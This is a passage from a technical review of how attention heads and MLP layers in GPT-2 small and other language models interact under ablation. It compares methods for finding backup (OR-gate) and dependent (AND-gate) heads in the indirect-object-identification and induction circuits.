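The interaction between two groups is the sum of all the terms that include at least one head from each. For example, backup head 10.2 and the three name movers have an interaction of +0.26. That figure combines three pair terms, three triple terms and one four-way term, and it doesn't show how much each contributes. Terms with opposite signs can cancel, so a group interaction of zero doesn't rule out gates between individual heads.

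The experimenter also has to know which heads to group. Vaidvanathan and colleagues suggest finding heads with similar functions automatically, but poor groupings would mix unrelated effects.

### Ablating heads at random

Random ablation doesn't require grouping the components first. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang et al., 2025) used it to find the heads that carry information from image to text in models that answer questions about pictures. Ablating heads one at a time was uninformative. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference.

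Kim and colleagues blocked the image information in many random sets of heads and fitted a linear model that predicts the answer's logit from which heads are intact. On average, the fit explained more than 77% of the variance in each of the ten models tested. Destroying the behaviour took more heads than restoring it did, and the gap was larger in bigger models. They suggest that the models use redundant heads.

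The linear model has no interaction terms, so it can identify the members of a gate but not the gate's type. Suppose each head is intact in half of the runs. In a three-way OR gate, head A matters only when B and C are both ablated, which happens in a quarter of the runs, so its coefficient is ¼. In a three-way AND gate, A matters only when B and C are both intact, which also happens in a quarter of the runs, so its coefficient is again ¼.

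A good linear fit doesn't rule out a gate. If a behaviour needs any two of three heads intact, a linear model still explains 75% of the variance.

### Recovering a few large interactions

Random ablations can also reveal interactions if only a few of the interactions are large. *SPEX* (2025) searches for the large ones using a Fourier transform. The transform rewrites performance as a sum of terms, one for each subset of components, and a term's sign depends on whether an odd or even number of components in its subset are intact. Each term's coefficient is an average over all combinations of intact and ablated components, so small errors remain small, whereas inclusion-exclusion can amplify them.

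*ProxySPEX* reduces the number of runs by about a factor of ten. It has three steps:

1. Run the model with many random subsets intact and record its performance.
2. Fit boosted decision trees, a series of small trees in which each corrects the errors of the previous ones, to predict performance from the subset.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees and keep the largest.

The method assumes that large interactions contain large lower-order terms. In tests on words and image patches, Butler and colleagues found that more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one member from an important interaction were also important. AND and OR gates fit this assumption. In both three-way gates, all seven non-constant coefficients have magnitude 1/8. The pair coefficients are +1/8 for AND and −1/8 for OR, while the single and triple coefficients are −1/8 for both. The trees performed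 poorly in a simulation with five-way interactions that had no such lower-order terms.

Butler and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions on US history. They studied three blocks of three layers, near the start, middle and end of the model, with 96 heads in each block. For each block they measured accuracy on 120 questions with 5,000 random subsets of heads intact, which took about two and a half hours. They used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to remove. On the remaining 111 questions, the resulting models were more accurate than models pruned using a linear fit or the best of 5,000 random subsets.

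Butler and colleagues report how much of the fitted variation comes from interactions between heads, within and between layers. This share, especially the part from interactions within layers, was markedly higher in the later layers. The result is evidence that interactions between heads matter for pruning, but it doesn't identify any particular AND or OR gate, because they don't report which heads interact or with what sign.

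Part of the within-layer share may come from the ablation method. Butler and colleagues set the removed heads to zero and scaled up the rest of the layer to compensate, so removing half of the heads doubled the outputs of the others. Each head's effect therefore depended on how many others in its layer were intact, even if the heads were otherwise independent. The same scaling applied in all three blocks, so it doesn't by itself explain the rise in later layers. Accuracy can also create interactions, because each question is scored only as right or wrong.

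Random subsets are poorly suited to large OR gates. GPT-2 small has three name movers and eight backups, for a total of eleven heads. If each head has an even chance of being intact, only about two of 5,000 random subsets would have all eleven ablated. For a three-way gate, about 625 would have all three heads ablated. Once a search has suggested three heads, testing them directly takes only eight runs per new prompt.

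## Attention heads that can replace one another

GPT-2 small's three name movers and eight backups are the best-studied candidates for an OR gate among attention heads. Wang and colleagues first found the name movers by path patching each head's direct connection to the logits, then tested whether these heads copy names in general. Given the vector of a name token, each name mover ranks that name among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they knocked out all three name movers, other heads took over the copying.

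Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe how Wang and colleagues identified the eight backup heads. Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, measured each remaining head's direct effect on the logit difference, and kept eight heads outside the other groups whose effect exceeded 2%, a choice they called arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave like name movers. The cutoff also considers only a head's effect after the knockout, so a head can pass even if its effect did not increase.

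*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) named this kind of compensation after the monster that grew new heads in place of lost ones. Researchers also call it self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) described two sources of self-repair that need no backup head. One is LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream. The other is anti-erasure, in which a component that normally counteracts a head's output stops doing so when that output is removed.

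### How much the backups compensate

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the compensation in GPT-2 small by setting heads to zero. Their prompts all follow one template, and the intact model's average logit difference on them is 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
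| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating either group alone does little damage, but ablating all eleven heads does more than twice the damage of the two separate ablations combined. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. Ablating the backups adds 0.30 to the damage when the name movers are intact and 1.02 when they have already been ablated. For random sets of eleven heads, the effects of ablation are roughly additive.

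The backups can also partly replace one another. With the name movers removed, ablating a single backup causes an average drop of 0.102. Eight such drops would add up to about 0.82, but ablating all eight backups together causes a drop of 1.02.

These eleven heads are still far from an ideal OR gate, because about half of the logit difference remains when all of them are ablated. Other parts of the model must produce that half.

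### Four changes that look like replacement

A positive pairwise interaction doesn't show that one head has replaced another. Suppose that ablating head A does less damage than expected and that a later head, B, seems to be the reason. At least four different changes would give the pair the sign of an OR gate:

| What B does when A is ablated | Does B's output change? | Damage from ablating B: A intact, then A ablated | Does holding B at its normal output undo the repair? |
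|---|---|---|---|
| Continues as before, having always done enough alone | No | None, then large | No |
| Takes over after being dormant | Yes | None, then large | Yes |
| Counts for more because LayerNorm rescales the stream | No | Moderate, then slightly larger | No |
| Stops suppressing the right answer | Yes | Negative, then none | Yes |

The first row is what Mueller calls overdetermination and the second is preemption. Only these two make B a substitute for A.

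Negative name mover 10.7 is close to the case in the last row. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating it raises the logit difference by 1.25 when the name movers are intact and lowers it by 0.27 when they have been ablated. Its interaction with the name movers is therefore about +1.52, more than twice that of any backup, but 1.25 of this comes from the head no longer lowering the logit difference.

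Gong and colleagues provide further evidence that backups are only part of the explanation. They calculated each head's direct contribution, which is the part of its output that directly affects the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John".

| Source | Intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| 8 backups | +0.567 | +1.680 | +1.113 |
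| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | +0.392 | +1.165 |
| Whole model | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

The head contributions don't add up to the total because MLP layers and the token vectors also contribute. The backups account for slightly less than half of the 2.278 that the surviving heads recover. The rest comes from the other 133 heads, which include both negative name movers. Rescaling probably doesn't explain their share, since multiplying every contribution by a common factor would not make a negative total positive. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their direct contribution rose, head 10.7 was repeatedly among the top eight. Much of the recovery may therefore come from heads that stop suppressing the answer.

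### The conditional co-ablation score

Gong and colleagues built a search method on the same comparison. The analyst supplies a set of heads to remove, S, such as the three name movers. For every other head, u, the method then asks whether ablating u changes the output more once S is gone. It uses four runs:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits, z₀.
2. Ablate u and record z(u).
3. Ablate S and record z(S).
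4. Ablate S and u together and record z(S,u).

The effect of u is z₀ − z(u) with S intact and z(S) − z(S,u) with S removed. Each effect is a list of changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. To turn such a list, v, into one number, the method takes its variance, weighted by the intact model's probabilities, p:

E(v) = Σ p(t) × [v(t) − v̄]², where v̄ = Σ p(t) × v(t).

The score is the growth in this number, averaged over prompts:

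score(u) = E(effect with S removed) − E(effect with S intact).

Subtracting the mean removes any change that shifts all logits by the same amount, since such a shift doesn't affect the softmax output. For small changes, E is about twice the KL divergence. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so it works on unlabelled prompts.

Runs 1 and 3 are shared by all candidates, so scoring the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that are not name movers takes 2 × 141 + 2 = 284 runs per prompt. With 48 prompts and one GPU, a complete scan took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

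Suppose only two answers are possible. E is then p(1 − p)d², where d is the change in logit difference and p is the probability of the right answer. Leaving out the constant p(1 − p), the score is the difference between two squares:

| Head | d with S intact | d with S removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dormant, then active | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Active, then more active | 1 | 2 | 3 |
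| Harmful, then equally helpful | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The score is zero for additive heads, whereas ordinary KL divergence would make them look like an OR gate. But the score gives more weight to heads that were already active. An increase of 1 counts three times as much for a head that starts at 1 as for one that starts at 0. The score can also miss a head whose effect changes direction without growing.

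### Why scores from the intact model can miss a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups look exactly like irrelevant heads until the main heads fail. Their example has a backup, b, and an irrelevant head, n, both with an activation of 1. The variable q is 1 while the main heads work and 0 after their removal. The logits are

z = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w,

where w is the change in logits that favours the right answer. With q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Ablating b changes nothing, and neither does ablating n. The gradient with respect to b is (1 − q)w, which is also zero. A score based on each head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must therefore give b and n the same value.

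With q = 0, the bracket equals b. The backup now supplies all of w, so ablating the backup removes the answer, while ablating n still has no effect.

This proof covers only methods that score heads one at a time. Information about how heads relate to one another, or what they attend to, can still identify a backup head in the intact model. This works surprisingly well in GPT-2 small.

### Why one comparison includes every order of interaction

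Joint damage is the sum of the single damages and the interaction terms. The damage from ablating S and u together, minus the damage from ablating S alone, therefore contains only the terms that include u. Also subtracting the damage from ablating u alone leaves only the interactions between u and one or more members of S.

For the three name movers, Gong and colleagues obtain the sum of all seven such terms without measuring each one separately. The sum is exact for the logit changes, but the score squares those changes, so the score isn't a sum of interactions.

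As with other group interactions, a score of zero doesn't rule out a gate, because terms can cancel. A high score also doesn't show whether a head backs up one name mover or only responds when all three fail. For IOI, the higher-order terms add little. A version using only the three pair terms ranked the backups almost as well, with an accuracy score of 0.927 instead of 0.941, but needed twice as many runs.

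### Recovering the known backups

That accuracy score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. A random ranking scores 0.5. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation on four samples of 96 prompts each, and treated Wang and colleagues' eight backups as the right answers.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
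| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect with the name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth, with normalisation frozen | 0.983 |

Ranking heads by their effect after removal mixes newly important heads with those that always mattered. Subtracting each head's effect before removal accounts for most of the improvement. This subtraction also raised the best gradient-based score from 0.665 to 0.938, so it matters more than how each effect is measured.

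Only eight of the 141 candidates are backups, so a ranking can have a high AUC and still place many other heads above them. Subtracting the earlier effect from the later one gives an AUC of 0.941, but the top eight heads include only four backups, and the top twenty include six. Dividing the later effect by the earlier one puts all eight in the top twenty and gives an AUC of 0.984. Gong and colleagues prefer subtraction because it is linked to the interaction terms and because division is unstable when the earlier effect is near zero.

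To check that the result depended on which heads they removed, Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, size of output change and depth. Removing these sets gave an AUC of only about 0.40, so a disturbance of similar size is not enough to reveal the backups.

One test of rescaling fixed every LayerNorm's scaling factor at its value in the intact run. The backups kept 81% of their growth, while the average growth of other heads fell from about zero to below zero. Rescaling therefore explains roughly a fifth of the backups' growth, and removing it makes the backups easier to distinguish from other heads.

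The labels are a weaker point because they came from an experiment that also removed the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set using only the intact model. They looked for heads that attend to "Mary" and copy names but contribute little directly to the answer. They found five such heads, of which three were documented backups and two, 11.1 and 11.6, were new. Conditional co-ablation identified these five heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

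Other signals from the intact model also do well. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers gives an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by attention to "Mary" gives 0.96. Only the second ranking requires knowing what a name mover does. For this circuit, an analyst could draw up a good list of candidates without ablating anything, but would still need ablation to show that they compensate.

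### Preventing the backups from responding

A dormant head that takes over for a removed head must change its output. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the name movers and holding eight other heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. These eight heads still made their usual contribution but couldn't respond to the removal.

| Heads held fixed | Further fall in logit difference | Documented backups among them |
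|---|---|---|
| The eight documented backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top eight by effect after removal | 0.03 | 1 |
| Top eight by similarity in output size | 1.97 | 3 |
| Top eight by best gradient-based score | 1.36 | 0 |
| Random eight | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |

The 0.57 is good evidence that at least some documented backups are recruited. Overdetermination would give zero, because the heads' outputs would not change. The response is also graded. Scaling the name movers down in four equal steps raised the average damage done by ablating a backup from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

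The other rows show that a large fall does not identify a backup. The gradient-based set contains no documented backups but causes more than twice the fall. Holding a suppressing head at its intact output would cause a large fall, because the head would keep suppressing the answer after the answer had lost its main support.

Gong and colleagues also ablated each set of eight heads together with the name movers and compared the results. Ablating the top eight by conditional co-ablation produced a logit difference that was on average 0.99 away from the result of ablating the documented backups. This gap is large relative to the intact logit difference of 2.57, and only slightly smaller than the gap of 1.24 for random sets. The match was better across the whole output distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random sets. The method therefore finds heads that take part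 in the repair, but it doesn't isolate the group that Wang and colleagues named.

### Which backups depend on the name movers

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the eight backups individually, and their results don't fit the usual account. The table shows how much ablating each head reduces the logit difference, first with the name movers intact and then with them ablated. The descriptions come from Wang and colleagues.

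| Backup | Behaviour | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.2 | Attends to both names equally and writes both | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
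| 11.9 | Attends to both names equally and writes both | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and writes negatively | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
| 11.2 | Attends mostly to the first "John" and favours that name | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |

A head that does the same job as another evidently cannot always replace it. Three of the four heads that resemble name movers have almost no interaction with them. Heads 10.10 and 10.1 help by about the same amount whether or not the name movers work, so their effects are additive. Head 9.0 has almost no effect in either case. The four heads together account for about a tenth of the summed interactions, while heads 10.2 and 11.2 account for four fifths.

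Head 11.2 is an unusual backup because it hurts performance in the intact model but helps once the name movers are removed. Part of its interaction therefore comes from it no longer doing harm, as with head 10.7. Head 10.2 is the clearest case of a nearly dormant head that becomes useful.

The order of the layers also rules out recruitment for two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and the third name mover, 10.0, is in a later layer. All heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them adds to it, so removing the name movers cannot change the output of 9.0 or 9.7. These two heads can matter more afterwards only if something later in the model treats the same output differently. The 0.57 from the freezing test must therefore come from the other six.

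### Whether the ablation method explains the disagreement

Gong and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used outputs from prompts with three unrelated names. The difference could matter because a name mover still outputs a name on such a prompt, although it is the wrong one. If a backup becomes active when it receives no name, zeros would trigger it, but outputs from another prompt might not. However, Wang and colleagues found the backups using averages over three-name prompts. These averages still mark a head's output as a name, so the backups can't require the name movers to output nothing.

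Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with three replacements other than zeros. The AUC was 0.974 with average outputs, 0.961 with outputs drawn at random from other prompts and positions, and 0.963 with random noise of matching mean and spread, so the ranking doesn't depend on using zeros. The replacement values came from ordinary IOI prompts, so this check doesn't cover the three-name prompts that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used.

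The difference in measures is probably more important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured only the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John", whereas conditional co-ablation measures changes to the whole output distribution. A head that raises both logits equally changes the distribution without changing the gap. Gong and colleagues report that, by their score, less than 1% of the effect of each of the eight backups lies in the Mary–John direction. A head can therefore have a high growth score while its effect on the gap stays the same.

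When both studies use the logit difference, their results agree for the group as a whole. The average damage from ablating one backup rises from 0.046 to 0.102 in Gong and colleagues' data and from 0.056 to 0.189 in Vaidyanathan and colleagues'. Head 11.2 accounts for much of the second increase, and without it the average rises from 0.116 to 0.182. The results also agree for head 10.6, whose direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 in Gong and colleagues' data.

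GPT-2 small almost certainly has backup capacity for the name movers. There is disagreement about which heads provide it, partly because the original label never required a head's effect to grow. An AUC calculated from all eight labels is higher when a method finds heads such as 10.10 and 9.0, even though they barely respond on the logit scale. Measuring all eight heads on the same prompts, using both zeros and three-name replacements and both measures, would show how much of the remaining difference comes from each choice.

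### Evidence from other behaviours and models

No other model has a documented set of backup heads, so Gong and colleagues used less direct tests. In eight models from the Pythia, GPT-Neo, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, they ablated the four strongest induction heads and chose ten more heads by conditional co-ablation. They then measured how much ablating all fourteen heads impaired each model's ability to copy a repeated random sequence.

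Ablating the chosen heads did more damage than ablating random ones in all eight models, with ratios from 1.9 in Pythia-160M to 22 in Qwen2.5-7B. The ratio averaged 6.7 across model families, or 3.6 without the Qwen model. But picking heads by their effect in the intact model worked better in three models, and the best gradient-based score had a slightly higher average ratio, 6.9.

This test can't establish that the heads form an OR gate, because it measures the total damage from removing them, not the interaction between them. Removing ten important heads whose effects simply add up would also do far more damage than removing ten random ones.

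A second test by Gong and colleagues addresses the question more directly. They ablated one group of heads in GPT-2 small, then fixed each remaining head, one at a time, at its output in the intact model. The further loss measures how much that head had compensated for the ablated group. They compared this measure with the head's growth score, using separate prompts for the two measures and three templates for each group.

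| Group ablated | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Name movers | +0.204 |
| Induction heads | +0.193 |
| S-inhibition heads | +0.066 |
| Duplicate-token heads | +0.030 |
| Mean | +0.123 |

The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from +0.047 to +0.201. The relation is probably real but weak, even for the name movers. Many heads carry almost no repair, so random error in their ranking may lower the correlation. Even so, a high growth score is a reason to test a head but is not evidence that it carries the repair.

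MLP layers can also replace one another. In GPT-2 small's Greater-Than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating MLP layer 1 reduces performance by 0.374 and ablating MLP layer 2 reduces it by 0.517, while ablating both reduces it by 1.107. The interaction, which is the amount by which the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects, is +0.216 with average replacement values and +0.194 with values from individual prompts, so the choice of ablation makes little difference here.

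### Choosing the first set

The main limit of conditional co-ablation is that the analyst must already know which heads to remove. Gong and colleagues treat finding those heads as a separate problem.

Removing an incomplete set of name movers may be enough. Removing only the one whose ablation changed the output most gave an AUC of 0.94, and removing two gave 0.97. Including irrelevant heads lowers the AUC more than leaving out name movers. Adding one irrelevant head to the three name movers lowered it to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Removing the S-inhibition heads instead gave 0.69, although they belong to the same circuit as the name movers.

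Trying every possible set of three heads in GPT-2 small would require ablating every trio and every group of four, about 17.7 million runs per prompt. Starting from single heads takes far fewer runs, because it amounts to testing all 10,296 pairs. For IOI, a denoising sweep would also identify the right set, since the three name movers are the top three heads in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' denoising results. The sweep works only if the main heads can restore the answer by themselves, so it would fail if they also depended on other heads whose signals the corrupted prompt had removed.

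## Attention heads that need one another

Most of the early heads in the IOI circuit lose much of their effect when a head they work with is ablated, unlike backup heads, which matter more when another head is removed. The simplest case of such dependence is induction, the mechanism by which a model continues a sequence it has already seen. Elhage and colleagues described how it works in small attention-only models.

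### Induction on a four-token sequence

Suppose the text so far is "cat red sky cat". The first "cat" was followed by "red", so the model should predict "red" again. Two heads in different layers produce this prediction:

1. At each position, a previous-token head records which token came just before. The record at "red" is "cat", the record at "sky" is "red", and the record at the second "cat" is "sky".
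2. At the second "cat", an induction head forms a query from the current token and compares it with these records, which act as keys. Only the record at "red" matches.
3. The induction head attends to that position and copies the token it finds there, "red", to the output.

Suppose a match scores 6 and a mismatch 0, and a token that gets the head's full attention gains 4 logits. The softmax gives "red" e⁶/(e⁶ + 3) = 0.993 of the attention and each of the other three positions 0.002. The logit for "red" is then 4 × (0.993 − 0.002) = 3.96 higher than the logit for "sky".

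| Heads set to zero | What happens | "Red" over "sky" | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The head attends to "red" | 3.96 | 0 |
| Previous-token | No key matches, so each position gets 0.25 | 0 | 3.96 |
| Induction | Nothing is copied | 0 | 3.96 |
| Both | Nothing is copied | 0 | 3.96 |

The pairwise interaction is 3.96 − (3.96 + 3.96) = −3.96, which makes the pair an ideal AND gate. But the two heads form a serial chain. Ablating the previous-token head while holding the induction head at its clean output still leaves "red" ahead by 3.96.

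The induction head's attention score also contains a true conjunction, because it is high only if the current token is "cat" and the stored record is also "cat". But the current token's identity comes from the token's own vector, so only the stored record has to come from another head.

### Induction in trained models

In GPT-2 small, several heads share each role, which makes the AND gate hard to detect. In Wang's copying test, ablating previous-token head 4.11 removed 1.9% of the model's gain on repeated text, while ablating five induction heads removed 60.8%. Wang chose those five by how much attention they pay, from a token in the second copy, to the token that followed its match in the first copy. In a two-head AND gate, ablating either head would do the same damage. Induction may well need some previous-token head, but it doesn't need 4.11 as long as others can fill the same role.

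Aghilar and colleagues found more direct evidence in the IOI task. They scored every pair among ten of the circuit's heads for synergy and redundancy, across all states of the other eight. Synergy is the largest amount by which the gain from having both heads intact exceeds the sum of their separate gains, and redundancy is the largest amount by which it falls short. Head 4.11 and induction head 5.5 scored 0.282 for synergy and 0.000 for redundancy. This means the two heads together added 0.282 logits more than they did separately in at least one state, and they did not overlap in any state.

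### The heads that supply the S-inhibition heads

The S-inhibition heads get their signal from the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, and all 36 pairs that Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested between the two groups have negative interactions. The table lists each interaction in logits, and its last column compares the sum of each row's four interactions with the damage from ablating the earlier head alone.

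| Earlier head | Damage alone | With 7.3 | With 7.9 | With 8.6 | With 8.10 | Total as share of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token 0.1 | 0.181 | −0.012 | −0.049 | −0.050 | −0.036 | 81% |
| Duplicate-token 3.0 | 0.544 | −0.064 | −0.099 | −0.167 | −0.116 | 82% |
| Duplicate-token 0.10 | 0.172 | −0.043 | −0.051 | −0.060 | −0.027 | 105% |
| Induction 5.5 | 1.082 | −0.067 | −0.240 | −0.503 | −0.203 | 94% |
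| Induction 6.9 | 0.443 | −0.025 | −0.131 | −0.295 | −0.069 | 117% |
| Induction 5.8 | 0.106 | −0.046 | −0.072 | −0.087 | −0.018 | 210% |
| Induction 5.9 | 0.380 | −0.023 | −0.099 | −0.162 | −0.118 | 106% |
| Previous-token 2.2 | 0.059 | −0.004 | −0.012 | −0.031 | −0.013 | 102% |
| Previous-token 4.11 | 0.451 | −0.037 | −0.127 | −0.252 | −0.079 | 110% |

No pair is an ideal AND gate. If head 5.5 had no effect without head 8.6, their interaction would be −1.082, which is 5.5's entire effect. The actual interaction is less than half that size because the other three S-inhibition heads still work. Ablating 8.6 causes damage of 1.214 when 5.5 is intact and 0.711 when 5.5 is also ablated, so 8.6 also keeps more than half of its effect without 5.5.

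For eight of the nine earlier heads, however, the interactions with the four S-inhibition heads add up to between 81% and 117% of the head's effect. If only pair interactions mattered, ablating all four S-inhibition heads would leave these eight heads with little or no influence on the answer and would make the ninth, 5.8, harmful. Ablating the four S-inhibition heads together and then each earlier head would test whether higher-order interactions change this.

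### The synergy map of ten heads

Aghilar and colleagues chose ten heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and one head each from the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token groups. They averaged over 30 sentences in each of five samples, and replaced ablated outputs with means from sentences with three unrelated names. The last column gives the average interaction for the same pairs in Vaidvanathan and colleagues' data, where a negative value means dependence.

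| Pair | Synergy | Redundancy | Interaction, other heads intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction 5.5 and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | −0.25 |
| Induction 5.5 and previous-token 4.11 | 0.282 | 0.000 | Not tested |
| Duplicate-token 3.0 and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 | −0.11 |
| Name mover and S-inhibition | 0.203 | 0.166 | Not tested |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | Not tested |
| Previous-token 4.11 and S-inhibition | 0.132 | 0.003 | −0.12 |
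| Duplicate-token 3.0 and previous-token 4.11 | 0.024 | 0.067 | Not tested |
| Duplicate-token 3.0 and induction 5.5 | 0.000 | 0.226 | Not tested |

Where the two studies overlap, both find dependence between the S-inhibition heads and each of the three earlier heads, with the strongest dependence for induction head 5.5. The synergy scores are higher than the values in the last column partly because each score is a maximum over 256 states of the other heads, while the last column uses only the intact model.

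Some of the paper's summaries don't match its numbers. It describes heads 5.5 and 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, with a net score of 0.193, but the four pairs of 5.5 and an S-inhibition head average 0.380, so at least one of them must score higher. The most likely candidate is 5.5 with 8.6, which had the largest interaction in the other study. The paper also describes pairs within a group as mainly redundant, but name-mover pairs and S-inhibition pairs both score higher for synergy than for redundancy.

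Aghilar and colleagues' main finding is that heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 have little effect on their own but a larger one in combination. Restoring one of them while the other nine heads stay ablated changes the logit difference by −0.235, −0.052 and −0.020 respectively. In their most favourable states, they add 0.783, 0.534 and 0.441.

This is good evidence that the three heads depend on others, but it doesn't show that ordinary patching misses them. Aghilar and colleagues treat restoring a head alone as equivalent to activation patching, but a standard noising sweep removes one head from an intact model. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' noising results, the three heads rank 10th, 12th and 7th out of 144.

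### Does an induction head need a duplicate-token head?

Chen and colleagues report an AND gate in which an induction head needs input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. In Aghilar and colleagues' results, by contrast, duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 look like partial substitutes, with a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy.

The two claims concern different pairs of heads and different outcomes. In Chen and colleagues' gate, the inputs are the duplicate-token and previous-token heads, and the outcome is the state of the induction head. Aghilar and colleagues pair the duplicate-token head with the induction head and measure the final logit difference. A duplicate-token head could both help an induction head detect the repeated name and substitute for that head by passing information about the repetition to the S-inhibition heads through a separate path.

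Earlier researchers described the first few MLPs in GPT-2 small as a chain in the Greater-Than task, which should make their interactions negative. Vaidvanathan and colleagues did find negative values between MLP 0 and each of the next three layers, from −0.286 to −0.391. But the interaction between MLP 2 and MLP 3 was +0.134, although MLP 3 was thought to rely on MLP 2. The measure captures only the net effect on the output, so substitution between two layers can mask one layer's reliance on the other.

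Even so, a strict version of Chen and colleagues' gate is hard to reconcile with the ten-head data. Restoring 5.5 with all nine other heads ablated raised the logit difference by 0.369, but it would have had no effect if 5.5 needed 3.0. And if 5.5 needed both 3.0 and 4.11, those two should have shown strong synergy whenever 5.5 and the later heads were intact, but their highest score in any state was 0.024.

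The ten-head test left duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 0.10 and previous-token head 2.2 running, so they could have supplied head 5.5 instead. An extension to 26 heads included all three. Pairs of a duplicate-token and an induction head then averaged 0.198 for synergy and 0.244 for redundancy, so their relation depends on which other heads are running. Pairs of a duplicate-token and a previous-token head still showed almost no synergy, at 0.040. But 26 heads have too many possible states to search as thoroughly as in the first test.

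Chen and colleagues' evidence for this gate is also indirect. They built one circuit by noising and another by denoising, and labelled a connection AND if it appeared only in the first. To check the labels, they cut one or two connections into the same receiver. For AND gates, cutting one did similar damage to cutting two, but they pooled this result across gates. In the standard account, induction needs only the previous-token head's output and the current token, so requiring a duplicate-token head as well would add to that account.

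A direct test would measure the induction head's attention from the second "John" to the token after the first "John" while cutting the head's connections from all the duplicate-token heads, from all the previous-token heads, and from both groups. If the AND gate is real, cutting either group alone should abolish the attention. If only the previous-token heads matter, cutting the connections from the duplicate-token heads should leave it largely intact.

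### Harm that depends on another head

The harm that the negative name movers do also depends on the S-inhibition heads, and it falls by about half without 8.6.

| Negative name mover | Harm in the intact model | Interaction with 7.3 | With 7.9 | With 8.6 | With 8.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | 1.249 | +0.173 | +0.366 | +0.630 | +0.447 |
| 11.10 | 0.828 | +0.112 | +0.249 | +0.420 | +0.220 |

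The likely reason is that S-inhibition heads direct the attention of negative name movers in the same way as that of ordinary name movers. With this input, a negative name mover attends mostly to "Mary" and lowers that name's score. Without it, the head would divide its attention between the two names and lower both scores, which would change the gap between them less.

This would be another serial chain, but here the S-inhibition heads' effect through a negative name mover is harmful, so the interaction, which has the opposite sign to that effect, is positive. The harmful effect also makes the ordinary damage figure understate how much head 8.6 helps the rest of the circuit. Ablating 8.6 reduces performance by 1.21 logits in the intact model and by 1.84 when 10.7 is also ablated.

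Neither an AND gate nor an OR gate describes this relation, because both heads are needed to cause the harm, not to produce the right answer. In Aghilar and colleagues' 26-head analysis, these pairs have strongly negative net scores, averaging −0.877, which the paper labels redundancy. This is one of the clearest patterns in the paper's map, and it would mislead a reader looking for backup heads.

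### Serial chains or true conjunctions

The 36 negative interactions could come from a chain, or from a conjunction in which both groups send separate signals to the name movers and each signal multiplies the effect of the other. The totals near 100% are consistent with both explanations. If four S-inhibition heads each supplied a quarter of one signal in the conjunction, ablating any one of them would remove a quarter of an earlier head's effect, and the four interactions would again add up to the whole effect.

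Other evidence suggests that a chain produces most of the effect. Wang and colleagues' path patching traced connections from the earlier heads into the S-inhibition heads. Name mover 9.9, which comes next, behaves like the last member of a chain. It contributed −0.052 when Aghilar and colleagues restored it alone and let it recompute its output without the S-inhibition heads, but +2.575 when Vaidvanathan and colleagues inserted its clean output into a corrupted run. That clean output already reflects the S-inhibition signal, so the signal does not have to reach the answer by a separate route. The two experiments also differ in their prompts and in which other heads they disrupt, so the comparison is only suggestive.

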